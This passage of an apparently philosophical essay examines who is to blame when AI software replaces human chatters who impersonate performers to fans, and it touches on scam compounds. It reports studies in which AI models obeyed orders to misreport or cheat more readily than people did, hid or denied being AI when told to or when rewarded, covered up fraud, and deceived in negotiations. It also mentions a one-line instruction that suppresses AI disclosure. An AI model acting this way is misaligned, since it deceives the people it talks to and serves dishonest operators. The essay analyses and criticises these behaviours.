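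The developer of the underlying language model is closer to the algorithm researcher, since most of its customers have nothing to do with fan chats. Kutz would judge it more strictly. He gives the example of an engineer whose control modules go into ordinary consumer goods and also, as the engineer has reason to believe, into land mines. Kutz considers him complicit because he keeps working with the company. The comparison is unfair to a developer that sells access to millions of strangers rather than working for one company. But a developer becomes more like the engineer as it learns more about how its model can be used to deceive. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel's team reported that a one-line instruction could stop leading models from admitting that they were AI, and said that they had told all the major developers.

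### After the chatters go

| Party | With human chatters | With software in their place |
|---|---|---|
| Performer | Lends her name and pictures, willingly or not | The same |
| Agency owner | Plans the deception and directs the staff | Plans the deception and sets up the software |
| Chatter | Tells the lies for a wage | No part |
| Platform | Hosts the chats and takes 20% | The same |
| Software vendor | No part, or a minor one | Builds a program that poses as the performer |
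| Model developer | No part | Supplies the model that the vendor adapts |

Replacing the chatter with AI reduces the number of guilty people without reducing the wrong to the fan. The chatter's blame does not have to pass to somebody else, because blame is not a fixed quantity. If five people rob a bank and each is fully responsible, the robbery is not five times worse than one by a lone robber who takes the same money, because the customers lose the same amount.

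The owner's blame for each lie hardly changes, since it was already as great as it could reasonably be. But the owner loses a few excuses. An owner whose chatter promised a fan a weekend together could sack the chatter and say he had gone too far. An owner whose software makes the same promise can't say that, because the owner chose the software, gave it the sales target and decided that nobody would check its messages. It is harder to say whether anyone must answer for a message that neither the owner nor the vendor expected, but that question is more about accountability than complicity.

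The main change is that blame moves towards the suppliers, who are few and far from the fans. Suppose 20 agencies each employ 14 chatters, and all of them switch to one program written by a firm with ten employees. Before the switch, 280 chatters each helped to deceive a few dozen people. Afterwards, ten people contribute to every one of those deceptions and never read any of the conversations. (The figures are invented.)

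These ten are better placed than any chatter was to know what they are doing. A chatter saw a handful of men and may have told herself that they were enjoying it. The vendor can see how much fans spend, how often they ask whether the woman they are messaging is real, and what the program answers. The ten are also better able to stop, since programmers can usually find other work. By Lepora and Goodin's measure, the average blame per helper probably rises when AI replaces the chatters, even if each vendor employee contributes less to any one lie.

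When an agency uses a drafting tool, only part of the chatter's job passes to the vendor. A chatter who reads each draft and changes it where necessary is still telling the lies with the tool's help. If she only clicks to send the drafts, she leaves nearly all of the deception to the owner and the vendor. Yet her name is on the shift log, so she may get the blame if something goes wrong. Agencies that keep a person in the loop to satisfy a platform's rules may in effect be paying someone less than $4 an hour to take the blame.

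### Whether the software is an accomplice

The program contributes more to each lie than anyone else does, since it composes the words. Nobody calls a gun complicit in a murder, however, and most accounts of complicity explain this by requiring a certain attitude from the helper. On the usual view, as Pauer-Studer describes it, a complicit person intentionally supports what the wrongdoer is doing.

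Kutz's account leaves room for a complicit AI because he defines intentions by their function, as states that connect what an agent perceives, believes and wants with what it does. A chat program may store a sales target, plan a week of messages around it and change its approach when a fan hesitates. Something in that program functions at least partly as an intention. If function is all that matters, a capable enough program might intend to play its part in the agency's scheme.

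Pauer-Studer requires more than this. She thinks of agents as reflective beings who can respond critically to reasons and who understand themselves partly through the norms they accept. By that standard, a program that pursues a sales target but cannot ask whether it should is not complicit.

On Lepora and Goodin's account, the program does not meet the responsibility condition for complicity. To meet it, the program would have to know that it was contributing to a deception, know that this was wrong and act voluntarily. Today's language models can explain clearly why it is wrong to impersonate someone, and they sometimes refuse requests, but it is disputed whether this amounts to knowledge. It is even less clear what acting voluntarily would mean for a system that a company has trained to follow instructions.

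So an AI would be complicit only if it understood that it was misleading a real person, could decline for reasons of its own, and went along anyway. Even then it might not deserve much blame, because the vendor writes its instructions and can replace it with a more compliant model, which puts it in a position like the bank teller's. The AI's complicity would not reduce the owner's guilt, just as a robber who persuades a teenager to keep watch is no less guilty because the teenager is guilty too.

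### "If I don't, someone else will"

A chatter with doubts about the job can tell herself that if she left, the agency would hire somebody else. Now it might buy a program instead. Vendors can use the same excuse, since a competitor would take their customers. Jonathan Glover's *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975) examines this excuse through the example of a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons. The scientist admits that it would be better if nobody did the work, but says that someone else will take the job if he refuses.

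Glover was sympathetic to consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act depends only on its results. Consequentialists find the excuse especially hard to reject, because they seem to have nothing to object to if the results are the same whoever does the work.

Glover first dealt with the claim that one person makes only a tiny difference. He imagined 100 armed bandits who raid a village, each taking one villager's lunch of 100 beans. The next week they feel guilty, so each takes one bean from each of the 100 plates. No villager would notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit leaves with a clear conscience, but the villagers are as hungry as before. He concluded that when people together cause a noticeable harm, each has done a fraction of it. Each bandit has still taken 100 beans, the same as a whole lunch. Likewise, if 30 chatters on successive shifts persuade a man that the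 performer cares for him, each is responsible for about a thirtieth of the deception, even if he would not have missed any one chatter's messages.

The claim that one makes no difference at all is harder to answer. People often reply by asking what would happen if everybody did the same. Glover, following an argument by the philosopher David Lyons, thought this reply failed. The scientist can describe the act fully as taking a job that an equally able person would otherwise take, and if everybody in that situation did so, the results would again be the same.

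Glover's own answer was to look at side effects. A scientist who refuses can do something useful instead, while the person who takes the post might otherwise have done nothing useful. Refusing on principle makes the work slightly less respectable and lets the scientist campaign against it without hypocrisy. Someone who takes the job while disapproving of it has to pretend constantly, and the pretence tends to spread to the rest of life. Glover also pointed to spirals, in which one person's choice affects other people's choices. When fewer people buy a currency, confidence in it falls, and then still fewer buy it.

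Glover admitted that these side effects do not always count against taking the work. They might favour it for somebody with a large family, little money, almost no chance of another job and an opinion nobody would notice. This is close to the position of Vallance's source, who was supporting her family on less than $2 an hour and whose refusal few people would have heard about.

A vendor's founder is in almost the opposite position. He can build other products, other people in the industry notice what he sells, and his investors and staff may follow his example. His choice also affects the results directly, because a competitor who would have sold the product anyway would often have done so later, less well or at a higher price. Suppose, using invented numbers, that his entry into the market brings automated chats to 100 agencies six months sooner, and that each agency has 1,000 fans who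 believe the performer is writing. That adds a total of 600,000 months of fans talking to a program, even if a competitor would have arrived eventually.

People who defend selling weapons to oppressive regimes also argue that the regime would get its weapons from somewhere anyway, so the sale makes no relevant difference to the harm. Christensen replies in *Selling Weapons to Oppressive Regimes* that such sales often do leave the victims worse off. This is plausible for chat software too, because every additional supplier gives agencies more choice and a better price.

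*The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets* (2017) tests what it calls the replacement excuse in an experiment where participants could act selfishly or leave the opportunity to another participant. They were more inclined to act selfishly if somebody else would otherwise have done so, but only where no social norm condemned the act. Fan chats may be such a case, since there is no settled norm about them and agencies keep saying that everyone does it. That would help explain why the excuse is popular there, but the experiment did not test whether the excuse is a good one.

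Some people reject the excuse without counting side effects. Glover called one such view the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the novelist's Nobel lecture. Under this principle, lies may come into the world and even rule it, but not through me. Glover admired people who live by this but doubted that it was a good guide, because someone who refuses to act while others suffer for it may care too much about keeping their own hands clean. He cited Bernard Williams's story of a traveller who can save 19 prisoners by shooting a twentieth. If he refuses, soldiers will kill all 20. If the traveller refuses only to protect his own integrity, 19 people die whom he could have saved. Glover also thought that people confuse admiring someone's character with agreeing that the person acted rightly.

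This objection is serious when people would die as a result of refusing, but nobody dies if a chatter resigns. Kutz also offers a less self-regarding version of the principle, in which the chatter should refuse because of what the agency is doing to the fan, and is accountable if she joins in. A burglar cannot excuse himself by showing that another burglar had planned to break into the same house the next night, because the householder still has a complaint against him.

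AI gives a chatter a new version of the excuse that someone else would do the job. She can argue that if she leaves, the agency will install a bot that reaches more fans and cannot care about any of them, so fans are better off if she stays. Unlike the original, this version depends on her making a difference. It is the traveller's reasoning on a small scale. It would be a good argument for a chatter who answered four lonely men kindly and talked them out of spending money they did not have, but it is a poor one for a chatter who meets her sales target every night.

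### The workers who were doing the typing

Chatters who deceive people may also be victims, most obviously in the romance scams run from guarded compounds in Southeast Asia. Between 2022 and 2025, Gressel's team interviewed 145 people who had worked in such operations. Traffickers had tricked or forced most of the 115 low-level scammers in the group into the work. The other 30 were more senior and included team leaders, money launderers and AI specialists.

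They described workplaces with personnel departments, training courses and quotas, where managers threatened people who missed their targets. Workers ran up debts from inflated charges, and one said the bosses had billed people for "breathing seaside air". A Malaysian survivor said the company supplied scripts to copy and paste, and training in how to give the target "emotional value".

The researchers mapped one division of about 300 people in Myanmar. They found that 87% of the staff only found targets and built their trust. The other 13% managed the operation, laundered the money and talked victims into the final payments. The study's abstract applies the 87% to scam labour in general, which data from one division can't establish, though the insiders agreed that low-level workers always did the work of finding targets and building trust.

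From late 2024 the researchers also asked about AI, and all 34 people interviewed in that period said it was part of their daily work. Workers pasted a victim's messages into ChatGPT, asked for a reply and copied it back. They also used it to translate and to make their English sound upper-class. The researchers found many interviewees through charities and survivor networks, so the sample is not random, but that is unlikely to explain why all 34 gave the same answer.

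Nobody reported a compound in which AI ran the whole conversation. The insiders said the main obstacle was cost, because trafficked workers were still cheaper than paying to use a developer's model. This may not last, given the later estimate that a simulated scam costs about 20 cents.

By 2025 AI had changed the captives' work without freeing them. Some operations were testing tools that would let one worker keep more victims talking at once. Full automation could remove the reason for trafficking people to type, and Gressel's team expects police pressure on the compounds to push the gangs toward it. A gang with no use for 260 typists might release them, but it might also force them into other work. The police would also have fewer compounds to raid, and raids are one way captives get out.

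Chatters for fan agencies are in a very different position, since most applied for the job and can leave it, but many still find it distressing. Vallance's source said that the fans often seemed "really nice" but were obviously lonely, and that some days she asked herself what she was doing there. She said the work made her question "even your conscience", and she worried about the strict pornography laws in the Philippines. Fernando told VICE that he had recently burnt out from the volume and intensity of the conversations, and that some men kept demanding things after he had refused several times.

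Software would spare them this, but it would also take away their pay. Fernando averaged £500 a month and had made as much as £2,500, though he said that many chatters earn as little as £250. Luke, the other chatter whom VICE interviewed, worked eight to ten hours a day for just over £300 a month, or about £1.40 to £1.70 an hour if he worked 22 days a month. Mylene Cabalona, who leads a union for outsourced workers in the Philippines, told Vallance that she was concerned about the lack of regulation and the harmful content, but also that such jobs can pay more than some entry-level work nearby and let people work from home.

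The number of chatters who have lost their jobs to AI is unknown. Their obvious alternative is other outsourced work, but AI is affecting that too. According to Fortune (2025), an International Monetary Fund spokesperson said that 14% of all workers in the Philippines could be at risk of being replaced by AI. About 8% of the outsourcing firms in an industry survey had already cut staff. By June 2026, CNA's *Outsourcing jobs in Philippines and India come under threat* (2026) reported that automation had begun to take over tasks in the Philippines and India.

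Workers who keep their jobs may find them harder. If agencies hand the small talk to a bot, as Jaris wanted, the remaining staff will spend most of each shift on the messages that Vallance's source found hardest to bear.

### Whether sparing workers makes up for deceiving fans

An agency can argue that even if its bot deceives fans, at least it no longer pays anyone $2 an hour to do so. This does spare workers harm, some of it moral. A boss who orders employees to lie wrongs them by making them act against their consciences, as well as by paying them badly. A bot probably has no conscience to act against, so the agency makes fewer people complicit in the deception.

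But the fan gains nothing from the chatter's relief. If a thief stops bullying his lookout, the shopkeeper he robs still loses the same money. The fan never agreed to bear a loss for the chatter's benefit. The agency also created the bad job, and it could have ended the wrong to its chatters by paying them properly and letting them tell the truth.

The comparison is more useful when the deception will certainly continue and the only open question is whether people or software will carry it out. If a gang will defraud the same 1,000 people whether it uses captives or software, software is plainly better, because 260 people are not held prisoner. Lepora and Goodin consider such choices in humanitarian aid, where an agency may have to supply a warlord to feed the people under his control. They think supplying him can be right, but insist that the agency has still contributed to a wrong and that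 it is better to admit this than to plead good intentions.

Gangs rarely face that choice, because they could stop scamming people. The number of victims is also unlikely to stay at 1,000, since cheaper conversations make it profitable to target more people. Suppose the 260 captives are replaced with software and freed, and the number of victims rises to 3,000. Someone might reasonably consider this an improvement if each victim loses $50, because captivity is so much worse than losing $50. It is much harder to consider it an improvement if many victims lose their savings, as they often do in these scams.

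The argument is even weaker for a fan agency. Its chatters are not captives, and losing the job may leave them worse off than keeping it. An agency that dismisses 14 people, saves the money it spent on their wages and deceives the same fans has helped neither group. It could spare the chatters without wronging the fans by telling fans that they are talking to a bot.

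## Staff who can refuse and machines that comply

A chatter can refuse to send a message, warn the fan, resign or talk to a reporter. If software does none of these things, an agency that replaces its chatters with software removes a restraint on its owner as well as changing who writes the messages. The second premise of the nothing-new argument would then be false, though comparing the old messages with the new ones would not show this.

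### Why the owner needs willing people

The sixteenth-century French writer Étienne de La Boétie argued in his *Discourse on Voluntary Servitude* that a tyrant has only the power his subjects give him, and would fall if they stopped obeying. An agency owner depends on other people in a milder way, because one person can't answer 15 inboxes day and night. Others have to learn how the deception works and agree to carry it out.

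Any worker can obstruct a deceptive practice. An applicant can turn the job down. A chatter can follow the script all week but decline to sell a video to a man who has just said he can't pay his rent. People who leave take what they know with them, and some later testify in court. Relying on human workers also lets outsiders in. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's reporter could play "PaintStrokes" because the business needed writers, and Koorimannil could smuggle records out of a scam centre because his captors had put him to work there.

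This restraint can matter even if most staff never object. Suppose each of 14 chatters has a 2% chance of exposing the agency in a given year. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.98¹⁴, or about 25%. If the owner switches to software that two people look after, the chance falls to about 4%. (The 2% is invented, and the calculation assumes that staff decide independently.)

### Cheating through a machine

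*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments on what happens when people hand a task to a machine and can profit by cheating. The first experiments studied the people giving the orders. Participants watched ten die rolls and reported each one, earning one cent per point. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest person earned 35 cents and someone who reported ten sixes earned 60.

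Some participants reported the rolls themselves. Others had a simple program do it and instructed the program in one of three ways.

| How participants reported | What they did if they wanted to cheat | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| By themselves | Reported a false number | About 95% |
| Through a program, with explicit rules | Wrote down which false number to report for a given roll | About 75% |
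| Through a program, with example data | Chose a set of past reports with inflated numbers | About 50% |
| Through a program, with a goal | Turned a dial from "maximize accuracy" towards "maximize profit" | About 15% |

These results come from a study of 597 people, and a second study of 801 people produced very similar results. Participants in the second study could choose whether to use the program, and about half did. The researchers had not expected explicit rules to reduce honesty so much, because writing a false rule seems as blatant as reporting a false number. But cheating was by far the most common when participants could ask for profit without mentioning a lie.

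These two studies compared people who used a program with people who acted alone, and neither included anyone who employed staff. A manager can give a human chatter a target of $300 a shift and leave the lying to him. So the 15% is good evidence that vague goals encourage cheating, but it doesn't show that they do so more when people give them to a machine than to staff. Köbis and colleagues do argue that there are more ways to give vague orders to software than to human staff.

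### Moral disengagement

Most people like to think of themselves as honest and expect to feel bad if they cheat. The psychologist Albert Bandura used the term moral disengagement for the ways people escape this guilt while doing what they would normally condemn. They may give the act a harmless name, tell themselves the victim doesn't mind, avoid looking at the results or treat somebody else as responsible. Fernando gave his work a harmless name when he called it sales. The insider who thought subscribers were "still getting what they want" was telling himself they didn't mind.

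Vague goals make this easier because nobody has to put the lie into words. An owner who writes "tell him it's really her" knows he is ordering a lie. If he instead tells software to raise revenue per fan by 20%, he can truthfully say that he never asked for a lie, and he may choose not to find out how the software met the target. Behavioural economists call this useful uncertainty "moral wiggle room".

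Handing a decision to AI may also make people feel less responsible for it. In *Trusting machines with morality*, Hüholt and Szech (2026) ran two experiments that gave 5,639 people a choice between two donations, a mosquito net for one child or vitamin A for seven. In the larger experiment, 27.8% handed the choice over when an AI could make it, compared with 18.3% when another participant could. People who handed it over felt less responsible, and the drop was larger when they gave it to an AI.

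Hüholt and Szech also found signs of self-persuasion. Participants who could delegate to an AI rated its moral ability higher when the donation was real than when it was hypothetical. Among participants who could delegate only to a person, opinions of AI did not change. The experiments show people shedding responsibility, but they don't show cheating, because neither donation was dishonest and nobody profited.

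In *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, Tontrup and Sprigman had participants divide $10 between themselves and another person. About 35% chose to involve ChatGPT, although this took much longer and ChatGPT only carried out the transfer by giving the recipient a payment code. Those who involved it gave away significantly less. Using ChatGPT may have eased their consciences, or people who had already decided to keep the money may have liked having a go-between. The first explanation seems more likely, because people with a generous disposition were more inclined to involve ChatGPT.

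A defender of the nothing-new argument can accept all this, since earlier research shows that people also use human agents to avoid responsibility. Long before they had AI, employers were saying that they had left the details to the sales team.

### The same order to a person and a program

Köbis and colleagues then had 390 people each write two plain-language instructions for reporting die rolls, one for a human agent and one for an AI. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and the researchers found no reliable evidence that people asked the AI to cheat more than the human.

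In a further study, 695 people earned money by sorting numbers, then told an agent how much of it to declare for a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross. On average, they wanted the human to declare 85.0% and the AI to declare 82.9%. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small. The nothing-new argument is therefore nearly right about the people giving orders, who want about the same amount of cheating from a human as from an AI.

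An earlier experiment, reported in *Corrupted by Algorithms?* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2023), also supports this. In it, 1,817 people rolled a die in private and reported the result for money. Most had first read advice from a person or from GPT-J, a language model. Advice to lie made people more dishonest whether a human or the AI had written it, and telling them who wrote it made no difference. Advice to be honest had no effect. A chatter is probably about as likely to go along with a lie suggested by a drafting tool as with one suggested by a team leader.

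People and machines differed much more in how they responded to orders. Köbis and colleagues recruited 975 people to act as agents in the die-roll study and 869 in the tax study, and gave the same kinds of orders to GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3. When told to cheat as much as possible, the human agents complied in about 25 to 40% of cases. The AI models complied in about 60% of cases in the tax study and 95% in the die-roll study.

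Refusing cost the human agents money. They earned five cents for each report that matched what the person giving the order wanted. Someone who wanted ten sixes was therefore worth 50 cents to an obedient agent. The real rolls included only two sixes, so an honest agent earned 10 cents. (Each agent received four orders, and only one of them, picked at random, counted towards the bonus.)

The wording of the orders doesn't explain the gap in compliance. Many human agents still refused orders written for a machine, and the AI still complied with orders written for people.

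Suppose 100 dishonest owners each order one plain lie. At these rates, human staff would tell 25 to 40 of the lies, and those models would tell 60 to 95. The owners are equally dishonest in both cases, and each lie is about as wrong whether a person or a model tells it. But the total wrongness is greater with the models because they tell more of the lies.

The researchers also tried to make the models more honest by adding reminders to their instructions. In the die-roll study, GPT-4, the oldest of the four, usually stopped cheating. The three newer models usually kept complying unless the user's message ended with an outright ban on misreporting. That is the least practical place for a ban, because a dishonest owner would have to add it himself.

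### What the die rolls leave out

These percentages can't be applied directly to an agency. The human agents were members of the public doing a short online task, and nobody had hired them to deceive. Refusing cost them at most 40 cents, while a chatter who refuses may lose the income that supports a family. In this respect the experiments probably overstate how often staff refuse.

The victims were different too. Cheating on the die rolls cost a research team a few cents, and cheating on the tax cost the Red Cross a little money. Some people who would do either might balk at telling a man with a sick mother that the performer is worried about her, so real chatters could be more likely to refuse. But the chatters reporters interviewed kept doing the job, so the need for a wage probably matters more. Reporters have less chance to meet people who read the job description and never applied,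 and nobody seems to have counted them.

The models are also out of date. The version of GPT-4 used in the later tests came out in 2023, and the other three models came out in 2024.

### Whether newer models refuse

Some newer models refuse to help with serious crimes, but most of those tested did not. In *I must delete the evidence* (2026), researchers told 16 models to protect a company's profits in a scenario where this meant covering up fraud and violence. Twelve followed the criminal instructions in at least half the runs. The four that resisted were Claude Sonnet 3.5, Claude Sonnet 4, and OpenAI's o3 and GPT 5.2.

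Claude 3.5 Sonnet was also tested in the die-roll study, where it complied with 98% of the orders to cheat fully. Evidently a model can refuse to hide a violent crime and still misreport a number. A model would probably treat telling a fan that the performer missed him more like misreporting a number than hiding a crime.

Some models deceive without an order. In *Is This a Bot?*, Wynne tested eight leading models, and all of them hid that they were AI when the business operating them told them to. Seven also claimed to be human without any such instruction if the task rewarded it. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) reports strategic deception by AI agents that bargained in simulations, and warns that the same could happen where firms train agents to maximise financial returns. An owner who gives such a model a sales target may get lies without asking for them, as can happen with some human salespeople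 on commission.

*RealityTest* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, is the largest test of whether models disclose that they are AI. The researchers asked people in 49 countries what they would say to find out whether they were talking to an AI, and collected 3,152 answers in five languages. They then put the direct questions among these, such as "Are you an AI?", to 17 text models playing roles such as a bank's customer service agent or an AI companion.

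Between 8% and 92% of replies plainly admitted to being AI, depending on the model. Models admitted it less often in scenarios that involved deceiving someone, such as a scam, than in customer service. When the researchers told the models that admitted it most often never to reveal that they were AI, the share fell to between 3% and 27%. Claude Opus 4.6 admitted it nearly 90% of the time with no assigned role, and less than 5% of the time under that instruction.

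The researchers grouped evasive answers with false ones, so a reply that doesn't admit to being AI isn't always a lie. But a playful evasion in the performer's name would serve an agency almost as well as a denial.

Many fans would never ask whether they are talking to an AI. The participants in *RealityTest* knew that their task was to find out, yet only 31% of their answers were direct questions. The share was lower in dating scenarios, probably because the question could offend a real person, and fans have the same reason not to ask. If 31% of people asked directly and a model disclosed that it was an AI in reply to 92% of those questions, about 29% of people would learn the truth this way (0.31 × 0.92). Others might find out in other ways, such as asking for a video call. Models released since these tests may behave better.

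### What the developers' rules require

The developers' published rules are stricter than these results suggest. According to Wynne, their specifications for model behavior and the usage policies of AI platforms share the principle that people should know when they are talking to an AI. Under Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, a business can give Claude another name and personality, but Claude should not deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks, even if the business wants it to.

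How easily a business can override a rule depends on the rule's rank. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that when rules or instructions conflict, the higher-ranked one wins. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) encourages businesses that build on the company's models to follow its principles on transparency and customization, but does not require this beyond what its usage policies demand. Firms that sell chat software to agencies are often such businesses.

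Other developers leave more to the customer. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (Ao and Wu, 2026) contrasts OpenAI and Anthropic, which both fix some rules that customers cannot change, with xAI, whose policy puts more emphasis on the user's control.

### Many consciences or one rule

A defender of AI can reply that human refusal was never much of a safeguard. Captives in scam compounds risk a beating if they refuse, and a woman supporting her family on $2 an hour can hardly afford to. People with more choice don't reliably refuse either. The doctors who signed Wyeth's papers presumably had other ways to earn a living. In Stanley Milgram's 1963 obedience experiment, 26 of 40 men obeyed a researcher's instructions to keep giving a stranger what they believed were electric shocks, up to the highest level.

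Milgram later found that refusal spreads. When two actors posing as fellow participants refused to continue, only 4 of 40 men went on to the highest shock. A chatter who walks out may likewise lead colleagues to do the same. An owner who runs 50 copies of one program has little reason to fear this, since the copies share the same training and instructions.

Firms also choose their workers. If a third of applicants are willing to deceive fans, an agency that wants 14 chatters has to approach about 42 people. The refusals make deception slower and more expensive but don't prevent it. They also leave about 28 people outside the agency who know what it does.

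Choosing a compliant AI model is much quicker than finding compliant staff. In one experiment, Köbis and colleagues let people pick an agent after seeing how each had reported past die rolls. People preferred dishonest agents, whether human or machine, and were more likely to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person.

The more hopeful reply is that one rule built into a widely used model could prevent more deception than many workers each following their own conscience. In *RealityTest*, OpenAI's GPT-4o admitted to being AI in 13% of its replies and the later GPT-5.1 in 86%. Whatever OpenAI changed between the two, every business that moved to the newer model got the change. Long shifts don't weaken such a rule, and agencies can't remove it by firing someone. If a developer got its model to refuse 90% of orders to deceive, that would be a higher rate than among the human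 agents in the experiments, who failed to carry out 60 to 75% of orders to cheat fully. The gap would be wider with real chatters, because agencies replace those who refuse.

But an agency can also replace a model that refuses. Only open models completed the romance scams that Francis and colleagues simulated, but a scammer needs only one model that will complete the scam.

Ao and Wu argue mathematically that a rule-bound AI may lose its users even if people value it at first. In their model, pairs of strangers do well if both cooperate, but each can gain more by cheating a partner who cooperates. Some people will cooperate if they expect the same in return, and others are selfish. Everyone acts through either a "moral" AI that can only cooperate or an unrestricted one that can also cheat, and both partners can see which the other has chosen.

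The moral AI helps at first, because two people who choose it can trust each other. But selfish people keep the unrestricted AI and exploit those who chose the moral one, so they earn more. The model assumes that whichever type earns more becomes more common, and eventually too few cooperative people remain for anyone to want the moral AI. Letting people refuse to deal with users of the unrestricted AI can prevent this, because both types may then choose the moral one. Ao and Wu's results come from a mathematical model, not observed behaviour, and real people may not become more selfish in this way.

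Widely shared rules can also fail everywhere at once. *RealityTest* found that the ban on revealing the AI sharply cut admissions in every model given it. With human staff, by contrast, an owner has to persuade each reluctant chatter to lie.

Fans can't see which model an agency uses, so unlike the people in Ao and Wu's equations, they can't refuse to deal with unrestricted models. A platform could refuse them on fans' behalf by allowing only chat tools that reliably admit to being AI. Without a safeguard like this, a developer's rule will mostly restrain owners who don't care enough about deceiving fans to look for another model, and a reluctant human chatter might have stopped many of those owners too.

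## Who answers for the deception

A person who has been deceived may want an explanation, an apology or some money back. A defender of the nothing-new argument can say that the person still goes to the same agency for these. A critic may reply that using a machine makes it easier for the agency to claim that nobody is to blame. Philosophers call it a responsibility gap when a harm has occurred but it would be unfair to hold anyone responsible.

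### Lifts that leave people waiting

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn were creating gaps in responsibility. He started from the idea that people are responsible only for what they control, meaning that they know the relevant facts and can choose between alternatives. With ordinary machines, it is usually clear who has control. Everybody knows what a candle does, so someone who burns down the house with one is responsible. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because no user could have expected it.

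Matthias then imagined an office building with lifts that adjust themselves to the traffic. One day they leave an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting at great cost. Nobody decided to leave him there, and the manufacturer could not have predicted it, because the lifts had changed their own settings since leaving the factory. Matthias concluded that in such cases nobody has enough control to be responsible. He thought society would have to either give up these machines, which he considered unrealistic, or accept this gap in responsibility.

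Language models fit Matthias's description well, since nobody writes their replies and even their developers can't predict them exactly. But he added in a footnote that the manufacturer might still be responsible for selling the lifts in his example without properly warning of the dangers. Someone can therefore be responsible for putting an unpredictable machine to work, even if nobody could have predicted what it did.

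### Too few responsible people, or too many

Friedman, in *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*, sorts those who have replied to Matthias into people who doubt that responsibility gaps exist, people who accept them without much concern, and people who find them worrying. *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* belongs to the first group and argues that moral responsibility is a flexible process that people can extend to new technologies. They have extended it before. A dog's owner can't control everything the dog does, but neighbours still expect the owner to apologise for a bite and pay for the stitches.

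In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener thinks that AI leaves too many people responsible. By responsibility he means owing the victims of a harm an explanation, and sometimes an apology. On his view, people owe this if they caused the harm and had a duty to guard against harms of that type, even if they did nothing wrong. He borrows Bernard Williams's example of a careful lorry driver who runs over a child through bad luck. The driver doesn't deserve blame, but it would be callous of him to tell the parents that the accident had nothing to do with him.

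Kiener thinks that if a driverless lorry killed a child, the software engineers, the testers and the people who designed its controls could all owe the child's parents an answer. He doesn't claim that any of them would deserve blame, so possibly no one would. But many victims want an explanation more than they want someone to blame.

When many people could be responsible, it is hard to hold any of them accountable. This is known as the problem of many hands, and it is older than learning machines. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* lists it first among four barriers to accountability that Helen Nissenbaum identified in the 1990s. The programmer who makes a mistake is usually not the user whose action does the harm. Designers blame clients for poor specifications, and makers say they cannot control how people use a system. Having many people involved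 doesn't mean that each is only slightly responsible. John Ladd, whom the entry also discusses, pointed out that one person's responsibility doesn't rule out another's.

Another barrier is the temptation to blame the computer. When a computer takes over people's work, responsibility for that work can seem to pass to the computer too. The entry, drawing on Ladd, calls this an illusion. An agency owner who says "the bot did it" relies on the same illusion.

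Danaher argues in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* that some responsibility gaps are welcome. People sometimes face choices where every option seriously wrongs somebody, and a machine could relieve them of part of that burden. A hospital with one bed left and two dying patients faces such a choice, but an agency deciding whether to tell fans who is typing does not, because it could just tell them.

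### An owner who means to deceive

In Matthias's examples, people use a machine for a decent purpose and it does something they did not want. The agency, by contrast, gets the result it wanted when its bot types "of course it's me". The owner may not know the exact words, but is still responsible for them, just as a man who sets his dog on a neighbour is responsible for the bite even if he doesn't know which leg the dog will go for.

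The owner also meets Matthias's conditions for responsibility. He knows that the software poses as the performer, he chose it over honest alternatives, and he can switch it off. Even if he gives the software only a sales target, he has connected it to an account with the performer's name and face, so he can't call the impersonation an unforeseen result of machine learning.

### A promise that nobody ordered

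Responsibility is harder to assign when the software tells a lie that the owner did not want. Suppose the owner instructs the software only to raise sales, and it tells a man in Leeds that the performer will have dinner with him in June if he buys a $200 bundle of videos. The man buys the videos, books a hotel and waits alone in a restaurant. The owner is annoyed too, because disappointed fans ask for refunds.

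The owner didn't know about this promise, but he could have known that promises like it were likely, since a sales target can lead software to lie, as it does salespeople. He could have forbidden offers to meet, tested the software first and read some of its messages. He is to blame for the promise, just as a landlord who never has the boiler checked is to blame when it leaks.

If the owner did take these precautions, the answer depends on whether he was also hiding who wrote the messages. Leaving the vendor aside, these people are to blame for what happened in Leeds:

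| What the owner did | If a chatter made the promise | If software made it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered it | Owner and chatter | Owner |
| Set a sales target and never checked | Owner and chatter | Owner |
| Forbade such promises and checked, but hid who was writing | Chatter mainly, and owner for the pretence | Owner, for the pretence |
| Forbade such promises, checked, and told fans who was writing | Chatter | Perhaps nobody |

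In the third row, the owner is hardly to blame for the promise itself. But the man travelled because the owner's pretence led him to think that the performer had invited him. The owner is responsible for that, just as someone who chains up a fire exit to keep thieves out is responsible for the people trapped inside, even if somebody else started the fire.

Replacing the chatter with AI opens a gap in responsibility only in the fourth row. A chatter who breaks a clear rule is to blame, but when software does the same, there may be nobody to blame. Kiener would say that the owner still owes the man an explanation, and it would be decent to pay for the hotel. But only an owner who has stopped deceiving fans and has taken care can use this gap as an excuse, which rules out an agency that hides its bot.

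The gap is wider in criminal law, because crimes such as fraud usually require proof of what somebody knew or intended. In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) considers an AI agent that commits a crime while pursuing a lawful goal. Legally, the agent has no guilty mind, and the person who set the goal may not have one either. Prosecutors would have a suspect if a chatter knowingly made a false promise to get $200, but if software made the promise, they would have to show what the owner knew.

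Krook also discusses Jaswant Singh Chail, who told a companion on the chatbot app Replika that he planned to kill the Queen. The chatbot answered, "That's very wise." The police later arrested him with a crossbow. Krook thinks a person who had encouraged Chail like this would probably have been guilty as an accessory. The judge found that the chatbot's encouragement contributed to the crime but did not decide whether the AI was culpable. To close such gaps, Krook proposes that people who use AI agents should be liable for commonly known risks without proof of fault. That rule might be too harsh for someone whose assistant books the wrong train, but it is easier to defend for a business that profits from what the agent says.

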